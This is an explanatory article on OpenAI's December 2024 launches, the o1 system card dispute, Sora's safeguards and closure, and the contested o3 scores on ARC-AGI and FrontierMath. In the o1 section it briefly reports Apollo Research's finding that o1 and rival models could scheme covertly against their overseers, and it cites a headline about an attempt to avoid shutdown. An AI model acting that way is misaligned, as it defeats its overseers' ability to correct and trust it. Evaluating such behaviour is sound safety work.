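# OpenAI's December 2024 releases and the o3 announcement

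## The launches of o1, ChatGPT Pro and Sora

OpenAI announced products by livestream every weekday from 5 to 20 December 2024, in a series called "12 Days of OpenAI". On the first day it released the full version of o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering, and ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month subscription to its chatbot. It opened the video generator Sora to the public on the third day, 9 December. On the last day it previewed o3, the successor to o1, without releasing it.

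The other announcements were smaller. According to TechRepublic's calendar, they were a research programme for customising models, the Canvas editor, ChatGPT inside Apple's software, video in voice conversations, folders for chats, web search for free users, developer access to o1, a phone line (1-800-CHATGPT) and links to more desktop apps.

### Reasoning models and test-time compute

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and spends roughly the same computation on each. If it starts with the answer, it does no more work on a hard question than on an easy one. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its working, called a chain of thought, at length before it answers. This helps because each new token can draw on the intermediate results the model has already written.

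In this kind of training, the model makes many attempts at problems, typically ones whose answers a computer can check. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the kinds of reasoning that led to right answers more likely. People don't have to write out example solutions. Habits such as splitting a problem into parts or dropping a failed approach become common because they raise the share of right answers.

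Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. A developer can increase it by letting the chain of thought run longer, or by drawing several samples (complete attempts at the task) and submitting a single answer, such as the one that most samples agree on. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, a majority vote over five samples raises that to at least 94%, using five times the compute. If the model gets a question right only 30% of the time, the same vote can lower that to 16% when the wrong answers coincide. A reasoning model's test score, including o3's, therefore depends on how much test-time compute it uses.

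The releases came as OpenAI and some of its rivals were seeing diminishing returns from their costly efforts to build better models, according to Metz (2024) in *OpenAI just added a new Pro subscription for ChatGPT*. Using more computation to answer each question offered another way to improve the models' results, and companies can charge that cost to the customers who want it.

### o1 and the $200 subscription

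OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024. The company told Metz and other reporters that the December version was faster and better at competition mathematics and coding problems.

ChatGPT Pro cost $200 a month, ten times the price of the existing subscription, ChatGPT Plus. It gave unlimited use of o1, the smaller o1-mini, the spoken mode Advanced Voice, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, which answers without a long chain of thought. Subscribers also got o1 pro mode, a version of o1 that OpenAI said "uses more compute to think harder". Its answers took long enough that ChatGPT showed a progress bar and notified users who had switched to another conversation. OpenAI did not explain whether the extra compute went into longer chains of thought, several samples per answer, or both. It pitched the plan at researchers and engineers, and gave ten free subscriptions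 to medical researchers at American institutions.

Pro mode's main advantage over plain o1 was reliability, which OpenAI measured with "4/4 reliability". This measure counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly in all four of four attempts. If the chance of a right answer on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing is *p*⁴. A model that is right 80% of the time on a question therefore passes about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

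| Right on a single try | Right on all four tries | Right on at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 94% |
| 80% | 41% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 96% | over 99.9% |

The right-hand column uses a far more lenient rule, which requires only one success in four. The same model with an 80% chance looks mediocre under the strict rule and almost perfect under the lenient one.

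The strict rule also reveals differences in consistency that an average hides. Two models could both score 80% on a test of 100 questions. If one has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, it will pass about 41 of them under the 4/4 rule. The other will pass 80 if it always gets the same 80 questions right and the remaining 20 wrong. A user who asks a question once and cannot check the answer would want to know which of these models they are using.

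OpenAI applied the measure to three tests: AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition; GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions; and problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, where it counted the worst of four samples as the model's submission. It reported that pro mode did better than both o1 and o1-preview in mathematics, science and coding. It also said that outside expert testers found the answers more reliably accurate and comprehensive, especially in data science, programming and case law analysis. The measure is harder to pass than the usual single attempt, even though companies naturally choose measures that suit their products.

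The ChatGPT Pro plan has outlasted o1. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled o1 and o1-pro for removal on 23 October 2026 from the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. By November, OpenAI no longer listed them among upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with their removal on schedule. ChatGPT Pro was still on sale, and an entry of 28 October in OpenAI's *Changelog* offers eligible Pro and Business subscribers up to $500 a month in free API credits.

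### Which o1 did OpenAI test?

OpenAI released o1 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests. Readers noticed that o1 scored below o1-preview, the model it was replacing, on a number of tests in the card, and the analyst Dylan Patel publicly asked what OpenAI had done to make o1 worse.

A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as Roon answered that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. The preparedness evaluations, OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, used an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of a model from one point in its training) that was worse at following instructions. Roon called the o1 that customers got "better than the preview in every meaningful way".

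Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, on the blog thezvi, that this reply made matters worse. A preparedness evaluation is meant to show that the model on sale falls short of some level of danger. Results from a weaker checkpoint are weak evidence that a stronger model does so, and Roon was saying that the released model was stronger. The card was also labelled as being about o1, with no notice that parts of it concerned something else. Mowshowitz also could not find results for o1 pro mode, which used more compute than either the tested checkpoint or the released o1.

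Roon argued in OpenAI's defence that the company intends these evaluations to certify that a model is not dangerous, rather than to show off what it can do, and that rapid progress meant it had to write more system cards than before. The first point has some merit. If the checkpoint was well below the danger threshold, a modest late improvement is unlikely to have carried o1 over it. OpenAI rated o1 "medium" for persuasion and for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "low" for cybersecurity and for acting autonomously. Mowshowitz did not think the true rating was "high" anywhere, though he would not have been surprised by another "medium" or two. The larger worry was the precedent, because a company that tests an early checkpoint, and does not push it hard, could one day release a model that is dangerous.

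The extent of the problem within the card is less certain. Roon's admission covers the preparedness evaluations and a set of machine-learning engineering scores. Mowshowitz believed the problem also affected the tests of refusals and resistance to misuse, partly because o1's results there were also weaker than expected, but this is an inference. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on 11 December which results described the released model, and had received no substantive reply two days later.

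However, METR, an outside nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, found that o1 performed about as well as people limited to two hours per task attempt. o1 reached this level after METR tailored its scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and act in steps. The result compares overall performance on a set of tasks, and does not mean that o1 could do anything a person can do in two hours.

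METR did not regard the result as a good upper bound on o1's ability. Its early work on the scaffolding had already raised performance significantly, which suggested that more work would raise it further. It judged that around 70% of the failures were probably spurious, such as a failure to use the tools correctly, and it had no information about the tool formats that o1 had met in training. Mowshowitz guessed that better tools might take o1 to the level of people given four hours or more. He also presumed from the strength of the result that METR had the final version of the model, though METR's wording is ambiguous on this point.

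According to Transformer's *OpenAI's new model tried to avoid being shut down*, Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that o1 and several rival models could scheme, meaning act covertly against their overseers to pursue a goal. Apollo thought catastrophe was unlikely because o1 was not capable enough.

### Sora opens to subscribers

Sora turned written descriptions, still images or existing clips into short videos. It was a diffusion model, which starts from what looks like static and removes the noise over many steps until a video is left. OpenAI had shown a first version in February 2024, and on 9 December it launched a much faster one, Sora Turbo.

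Depending on their plan, users could make videos up to 20 seconds long at up to 1080p. According to OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024), Plus subscribers could make up to 50 videos a month at 480p, or fewer at 720p, at no extra charge. Pro subscribers got ten times the usage, with higher resolutions and longer clips. OpenAI warned that Sora often got physics wrong and struggled with complex actions over long durations. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) that so many people tried to sign up on the first day that OpenAI temporarily stopped creating accounts.

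Sora's launch excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). *Sora UK 2026* (Gray, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave no specific reason and opened Sora there on 28 February 2025. People under 18 could not use it anywhere.

OpenAI said it restricted uploads of people to Sora, so only a small group of early testers could start from a photo or video of a real person. The Associated Press described the restriction more broadly, writing that most users could not depict people. Uploads were the way to make a deepfake of a specific person. For written prompts, OpenAI relied on other measures, including software that rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures.

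Every Sora video carried C2PA metadata, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, and a visible watermark by default. Artists with early access told OpenAI that the watermark got in the way of their work, so the company let paying users download files without it while keeping the metadata, according to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024). OpenAI also built an internal search tool to help its investigators tell whether a clip had come from Sora, and called these measures imperfect.

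Outside red teamers, people a developer asks to look for ways its product can do harm, worked from nine countries between September and December 2024 and tested more than 15,000 generations. OpenAI used their findings to tighten its filters before launch. Separately, more than 300 early users in over 60 countries had made more than 500,000 requests over nine months. None of these figures measures how much harmful material still got through.

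For one safeguard OpenAI did publish detailed counts. It built a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, to detect pictures of real children. Sora refused to animate any image that the classifier flagged. Drawings and cartoons of children were acceptable if they were not sexual, so the classifier had to tell a real child from an adult and also from a fictitious child. OpenAI tried it on 4,974 images:

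| Type of image | Number | Flagged as a real child |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 |

The classifier caught 1,555 of the 1,589 images of real children and missed 34, a recall of 97.86%. Of its 1,921 flags, 1,555 were correct, a precision of 80.95%. A classifier that flags more readily misses fewer children but blocks more harmless pictures, and OpenAI reasonably leaned towards flagging. Of the 366 false alarms, 323 were pictures of fictitious children, so the errors mostly affected people working with animation and illustration, who lost nearly a third of the child characters that the policy allowed them.

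The precision figure also depends on the mix of images, and almost a third of this test set showed real children. If only one upload in a hundred showed a real child and the rest showed real adults, the error rates in the table would produce about 98 correct flags and 260 false ones per 10,000 uploads. Precision would fall to about 27%, and most of the blocked uploads would show adults, even though the classifier was no less accurate. OpenAI acknowledged that age-prediction models may systematically underestimate the age of people from some racial groups, in which case those people would be refused disproportionately often.

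### The closure of Sora

OpenAI released a new Sora model and a social video app on 30 September 2025 (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). TechInformed reported that OpenAI withdrew the December 2024 version from American users on 13 March 2026. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was ending Sora.

The app and the website closed on 26 April 2026. The API, launched only in October 2025, was due to close on 24 September 2026, and it did. Gray confirmed the closure in October, and OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns did not include the Videos API.

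OpenAI cited focus and computing power as its reasons for discontinuing Sora. In a statement in CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, a spokesperson pointed to growing demand for compute and said the Sora team would continue its research on simulating the world to advance robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that Sora had been using a significant amount of compute when all the leading AI companies were short of it. OpenAI wanted that capacity for coding tools and business customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*.

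Falling use probably made the decision easier, though the spokesperson did not mention it. Downloads of the app had dropped 45% by January, Axios noted, citing TechCrunch. The closure also ended an agreement under which Disney was to license more than 200 characters for AI video and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, though no money had changed hands. In October 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* that OpenAI was in talks to hand the model to a startup that makes film production tools, but they had not settled terms.

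## The o3 preview and its ARC-AGI score

OpenAI previewed o3 on 20 December 2024 and announced a smaller, cheaper version called o3-mini. Chief executive Sam Altman said that o3-mini would launch around the end of January and o3 shortly afterwards. The results shown that day came from what OpenAI's posts called "an early version" of o3, as quoted in LatestLY's *Sam Altman-Run OpenAI Unveils o3 and o3-mini Models for Public Safety Testing* (2024). ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI tests, later named this version o3-preview.

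o3 scored 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, reached a Codeforces rating of 2,727 against o1's 1,891, and got 96.7% on AIME 2024 against o1's 83.3%. It also solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had stayed at around 2%.

Outside safety researchers could apply to test the models before release, starting with o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested that they build new evaluations or create controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model could cause serious harm. OpenAI said the programme did not replace its formal testing. Applications closed on 10 January 2025.

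OpenAI also published *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a paper on a new method of safety training. Models usually have to infer the difference between safe and unsafe prompts from examples. The new method teaches a reasoning model the text of written safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. Another model scores the answers against the rules, and training rewards those that comply, as BlueDot Impact's *Deliberative alignment* explains. This is meant to help the model notice disguised requests, such as one written in cipher, without refusing harmless ones. In an OpenAI chart described in programmer Simon Willison's *Live blog* (2024), o1 scored about 0.9 out of 1 for resisting attempts to trick it into breaking its rules, and GPT-4o scored about 0.4. o1 was also slightly better at not refusing harmless prompts.

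### How ARC-AGI-1 works

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each task gives a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, which all follow the same unstated rule. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the output for a new input. Here is a small invented example, in which letters stand for colours and dots for empty squares:

| | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
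|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, input | R · · | · · B | · · · |
| Example 1, output | R · · | R · B | R · B |
| Example 2, input | · G · | · · · | Y · · |
| Example 2, output | · G · | · G · | Y G · |
| Test, input | · · Y | B · · | · R · |

Each coloured square extends down to the bottom of the grid, so the answer is "· · Y", "B · Y", "B R Y". Real grids are usually larger and their rules less obvious. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said on the livestream that every task requires a different skill because the test is meant to measure learning on the spot rather than memory. Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing* includes a machine transcript of the event.

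Anyone can download the 400 fairly easy tasks in the public training set and the 400 harder ones in the public evaluation set. ARC Prize keeps a private set for its competition, where entries run without internet access. This rules out commercial models, which run on their developers' computers, so ARC Prize scores them on 100 other unpublished tasks, called the semi-private set. ARC Prize currently requires developers to agree not to retain these tasks, but acknowledges that some could still leak over time.

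The public leaderboard also limited the cost of running a system to $10,000. According to ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, a program with unlimited computation could solve the puzzles by trying huge numbers of possible rules. A cost limit makes that approach less useful.

### The scores

At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested o3-preview with two numbers of samples per task. The results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024):

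| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| Public evaluation (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o had scored 5% in 2024. o1 scored between 25% and 32% on the semi-private set, depending on its effort setting. Outside developers had scored higher by building systems around existing models. The engineer Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write and refine many candidate programs for each puzzle, which raised its semi-private score from 5% to 43%. Just before o3 appeared, the record on these tasks was Jeremy Berman's 53.6%, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

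Kamradt told viewers that human performance was comparable to an 85% threshold and called passing it a major milestone. Human scores vary, however, and two people who took the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

A test of 100 tasks is also fairly imprecise. If a system has a true success rate of *p* on tasks of this kind, the standard error of its score on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is 4.3 percentage points for the lower score and 3.3 for the higher one, so the 95% confidence intervals are about 67% to 84% and 81% to 94%. o3-preview was clearly far ahead of o1, but its higher score exceeded the 85% mark by less than one standard error. The benefit of extra samples is better established, since the score also rose on the 400 public tasks, where the standard errors are below 2 points.

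### More attempts, not longer ones

ARC Prize reported that the high-compute setting used roughly 172 times as much computation as the low one. Judging by the token counts, o3 made 171 times as many attempts at each task, each about as long as before, although Kamradt described the setting on stage as asking o3 "to think longer". On the 100 tasks of the semi-private set, the low setting used 33.5 million tokens with 6 samples per task, and the high setting used 5.7 billion with 1,024. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per sample. The time per task rose only from 1.3 to 13.8 minutes, so many attempts must have run in parallel.

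The public-set figures don't fit this pattern. They imply about 46,000 tokens per sample at the low setting and 23,000 at the high one. The high-compute run may have drawn about 512 samples per task instead of the listed 1,024, since 512 samples at 46,000 tokens each would give almost exactly the reported total.

OpenAI has not published how o3-preview turned 1,024 attempts into an answer. ARC Prize recalled in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* that OpenAI had told it to set a number of samples separately from the reasoning effort. ARC Prize gave this as an example of parallel sampling, in which a vote or another form of consensus decides the result. A vote is therefore likely, though a separate model could have scored the attempts instead.

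If the final answer was chosen by vote, the extra samples helped on puzzles where the right answer was the most common one, but by too small a margin for six samples to show reliably. Suppose o3 produces the right grid in 40% of attempts and its most common wrong grid in 20%. The wrong grid will quite often tie or win among six samples, but almost never among 1,024. Still more samples would have added little, because o3's most common answer would be wrong on most of the remaining puzzles.

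The returns to extra compute were already low. The semi-private score rose 11.8 points over slightly more than seven doublings, or about 1.6 points per doubling.

### What the answers cost

o3-preview never went on sale, so it had no price. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the tokens by the price of another OpenAI model, and changed its choice of model twice. The high-compute setting used 57 million tokens per semi-private task, which makes the estimate very sensitive to that choice:

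| Assumed price per million tokens | Cost per task, 6 samples | Cost per task, 1,024 samples | Whole run, 6 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (December 2024) | $20 | $3,420 | $2,010 |
| $600 (o1-pro's price, used from March 2025) | $201 | $34,200 | $20,100 |
| $80 (o3-pro's price, used from December 2025) | $27 | $4,560 | $2,680 |

The high-compute costs were withheld from the original table. Willison (2024) noted in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* that the table listed $6,677 for the six-sample run on the public set, and multiplied that figure by 172 to estimate about $1.15 million for the high-compute public run. The six-sample run's cost works out to $60 per million tokens, and at that rate the high-compute run's token count implies about half of Willison's estimate.

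Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, defended the switch to o1-pro's price, saying that o1-pro was closer to o3 in its use of test-time compute, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. But if o1-pro's price was high because the model drew several samples for each answer, which OpenAI has not confirmed, then applying that price to every token of all 1,024 samples counts the parallel work twice. Using o3-pro's price raises the same doubt, though the possible overcount is smaller. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper on the successor test, gave a different figure, $20,000 per task, which does not match an estimate based on any of the three prices.

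ARC Prize's current table also appears to contain an outdated figure. It lists the cost of the six-sample public run as $66,772, or about $600 per million tokens, while the other three rows use $80 per million. At that rate, the run would cost $8,880.

Repricing also affected whether the 75.7% score qualified for the leaderboard. ARC Prize had accepted it because the run cost less than the $10,000 limit. At o1-pro's price the same run cost about $20,100, yet ARC Prize still listed it in June 2025, at $200 per task. The December 2025 price brought the run back under the limit. The high-compute run exceeded the limit at all of these prices, with a total of $342,000 even on the lowest estimate. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) noticed that the high-compute run had disappeared from the leaderboard's chart after the March repricing and attributed this to a limit of $10,000 per task, but the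 limit applies to a whole run.

ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. It now estimates that o3-preview cost about five times as much per task with six samples and about 900 times as much with 1,024. The larger run solved about 12 more of the 100 tasks, at an extra cost of around $38,000 for each additional task solved. The o3-preview figures are based on retail prices, and OpenAI's own computing costs are unknown.

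### The dispute over training data

ARC Prize labelled o3 "tuned" in its results chart. It explained in its announcement that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 tasks, and had shared no further details. On the livestream, an OpenAI speaker called ARC-AGI a benchmark the company had been targeting. Altman then began to say that OpenAI had not done specific work for it, but did not finish the sentence.

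An OpenAI employee later said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data and that OpenAI did no further fine-tuning for particular subjects on the final checkpoint. Chollet said that the training set exists to be trained on, and that as far as he could tell OpenAI had not generated extra ARC-style puzzles. These statements imply that OpenAI did not make a special version of o3 for ARC, but leave open how it used the 300 tasks in training. If OpenAI included them in reinforcement learning, o3 may have practised each one many times.

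The rules allow anyone to train on the public tasks, and competition entrants do. Each task has its own rule, so knowing the training answers doesn't reveal the test answers. Training can still help by teaching a model the format and recurring ideas, such as symmetry, counting and filling in shapes.

The stronger objection, which Ord made in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), is that OpenAI had tuned o3 but not o1 for the test, so an unknown part of the gain came from the tuning. He added that ARC Prize had never tested the two models at the same cost. Both points are right, although o1 may have seen some ARC puzzles too, since the public tasks and their solutions have long been on GitHub. In April 2025 Ord also argued that o3 was barely above o1's trend at ARC Prize's revised price of $600 per task, but this argument became much weaker when the estimate fell back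 to $27.

Some commentators thought o3 should be compared with the competition entries, which also train on the public tasks. This comparison makes its lead look smaller. The winning entry in 2024 scored 53.5% with far less computation, and ARC Prize found that combining a large number of competition entries could reach 81% on the private set.

A test of o3 without the ARC training would have resolved much of this uncertainty. ARC Prize said in December that it had "not yet tested" such a model, and OpenAI released no comparison of its own. Such a model may never have existed, because if the puzzles were mixed into o3's general training, as the employee's account suggests, OpenAI would have had to repeat some of that training to produce one.

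Some critics also suspected that OpenAI had trained on the semi-private tasks, which had passed through its computers when ARC Prize tested earlier models. There is no direct evidence of this. A model that had memorised those tasks should do unusually well on them compared with the public ones, but o3-preview scored 7.1 points lower on the semi-private set with six samples and 4 points lower with 1,024. Earlier models had shown similar gaps, of 4 points for GPT-4o and 7 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

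### The o3 that went on sale

OpenAI released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed to ARC Prize that it was not the one tested in December. On the semi-private set, the released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The medium run returned answers for 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, so a complete run could have reached 60% at most.

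The released o3 accepted images as well as text, unlike the text-only o3-preview. OpenAI had adjusted the released model for chat and other products, and did not offer customers as much test-time compute as o3-preview had used. It also had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI, though ARC Prize thought some indirect exposure was likely. Any of the other changes could account for part of the drop from 75.7% to 53%, so the drop does not measure how much the ARC training had contributed.

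At the high setting, released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks before the runs timed out or failed, and got 82% of those right. That is about 30 tasks, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, which is too wide a range to show that it nearly matched o3-preview. The 37 tasks were also not a random sample, since answers that came back sooner were more often correct and the missing tasks tended to be ones that weaker models also failed. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard and predicted that a fuller test would lower the score. By June, it was listing released o3 at 60.8% on the high setting.

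That was still almost twice o1's best score, and it cost $0.50 per task. OpenAI had cut the model's price by 80% that month (Willison, 2025).

### The same score in 2026

In January 2025 Ord guessed that AI would take years, though fewer than six, to beat 88% on this test at the cost of human labour, but it took about one year. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per task, according to an ARC Prize post that Willison quoted. Early in 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% at $0.52 per task, as thezvi reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

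Claude Opus 4.8 at its low setting comes closest to matching o3-preview's 87.5%. It scored 88.0% at $0.67 per task, according to posts collected in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. That is about 6,800 times cheaper than the $4,560 estimate for o3-preview, or about 5,100 times cheaper if o3-preview is priced at the original $60 per million tokens. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the puzzles, since the public ones have been online since 2019 and the semi-private ones have passed through many companies' systems.

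## The FrontierMath score and OpenAI's access to the problems

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch kept nearly all of the problems unpublished so that models could not learn the answers from the web. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. In January 2025, it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

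### How FrontierMath works

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems, which cover most of modern mathematics, from number theory to category theory. A model submits a short Python program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an exact symbolic expression. Each answer scores one point if correct and zero otherwise. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, models can also run Python code while working on a problem in Epoch's own tests.

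Blind guessing almost never works, because the answers are typically large numbers or complicated expressions. But FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so a model can sometimes solve a problem without being able to prove its answer. It might compute a few small cases, spot a pattern and apply it to the large case in the question. A mathematician would still have to prove that the pattern holds. One contributor, commenting on the blog post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, wrote that the problems vary greatly in how guessable they are.

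The problems also vary in difficulty. After the o3 announcement, Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that about 25% of them were at the level of undergraduate courses or the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. Another 50% were at the level of graduate exams, and 25% resembled early research. Epoch calls these Tiers 1, 2 and 3. A model could therefore score 25% without solving anything above Tier 1.

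### What OpenAI claimed

OpenAI's chart, which appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, shows o3 scoring 25.2% and the previous best model 2.0%. On the livestream, Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said the company could get over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings", BusinessGhana reported.

In the livestream, o3's bar had two shades, which OpenAI did not explain. One viewer put the darker part at about 7%, while Glazer later described the lower score only as 10% or less. The darker part may have been the score from a single ordinary attempt, and the full bar the score with much more test-time compute, perhaps with a vote over many samples. Glazer did not know what the higher score meant, but suggested some combination of extreme compute, tools, scaffolding and voting. If the darker part was the ordinary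 score, o3 did roughly three to five times as well as the previous best model under similar conditions, rather than twelve times.

Even experts found the score hard to interpret. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer was shocked by it and expected o3 to easily win gold at the IMO, where contestants must write proofs. Its author, a former IMO silver medallist, later tried o3-mini, which had a similar FrontierMath score in OpenAI's tests, and knew of no recent IMO problem that it could solve. However, the author used the ordinary chat interface, which gave the model far less time to reason than OpenAI had.

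### How the funding came to light

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch then approached several potential funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Under the agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement publicly. Epoch asked for permission before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024 but did not get it in time, and the paper did not mention OpenAI.

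On 20 December, hours before the o3 livestream, Epoch posted a fifth version of the paper with a new footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." The footnote did not mention ownership or access to the solutions.

Many of the mathematicians still did not know about OpenAI's role. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors. In January 2025 a contractor on the project wrote on the forum LessWrong that most contributors had expected that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and solutions.

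Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized in reply. He confirmed that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said the company had promised verbally not to train models on them. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quoted the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who accused OpenAI of structuring its presentation to make o3 look closer to AGI than it was. OpenAI had not yet told Meyer whether it had used its access in training o3.

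Epoch AI then published the main terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had access to the statements and solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

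The holdout set was not ready when OpenAI announced its score. Besiroglu's first reply suggested that it already existed, but Glazer said Epoch was still developing it, and the formal clarification said Epoch was "finalizing" it.

Epoch's accounts also differ on what it was allowed to tell contributors. Besiroglu wrote that the contract specifically prevented Epoch from disclosing its funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. According to the clarification, the contract did not stop Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Both statements can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it. Besiroglu said that Epoch had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was providing funding, without naming the lab. However, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch had disclosed the OpenAI relationship to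 contributors who explicitly asked.

### Did OpenAI train on the problems?

If OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, the model could have reproduced memorized answers instead of working them out. A verbal promise not to train on the problems was weak protection because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it.

Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, gave a more detailed denial, which a user called bruce reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. McAleese said OpenAI had not trained on FrontierMath problems, on anything derived from or inspired by them, or on any other data aimed at the test. According to McAleese, OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had frozen o3's training data, and looked at the results only after it had picked the checkpoint to announce. Glazer believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it without testing the model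 on the holdout set.

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a holdout score for o3-preview, though it has for later models, including GPT-5.4 Pro in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI later commissioned Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, two of which are public.

| Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
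| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the others, with a standard error of about 7.5 points. The reverse was true on Tier 4, where it scored lower on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant, but with a standard error that large, the test on Tiers 1–3 could easily miss a modest advantage from memorisation.

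Tier 4 is the cleaner comparison because OpenAI lacks even the statements of the held-out problems in that tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the earlier GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them held out. If access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, about three of the eight would be expected to be held out. These results count against large-scale memorisation by later OpenAI models but are only indirect evidence about o3-preview.

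### Did OpenAI use the test to steer its research?

A company can benefit from a test without training its models on it. If its researchers can score every experimental model, they can keep the training methods that raise the score. This partly fits the final model to the test and also helps the company build more capable models. A company that only received Epoch's score for each finished model would learn much less.

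As Besiroglu described it, the verbal promise covered only training. McAleese went further, saying that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". If his account of the timing is right, the test could not have influenced the checkpoint OpenAI announced.

McAleese's statement does not cover later models. In March 2025, the contributor who had commented on guessable answers thought OpenAI was now probably using FrontierMath, at least indirectly, to guide its work. A holdout set is poor at detecting this. Methods that OpenAI chose because they worked on 237 problems would probably also work on 53 similar ones, so both scores would rise.

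### Did Epoch mislead the mathematicians?

The complaint about the contributors is the best supported of the three, because Epoch largely conceded it. Besiroglu wrote that the mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work and that Epoch should have made this a non-negotiable part of the contract.

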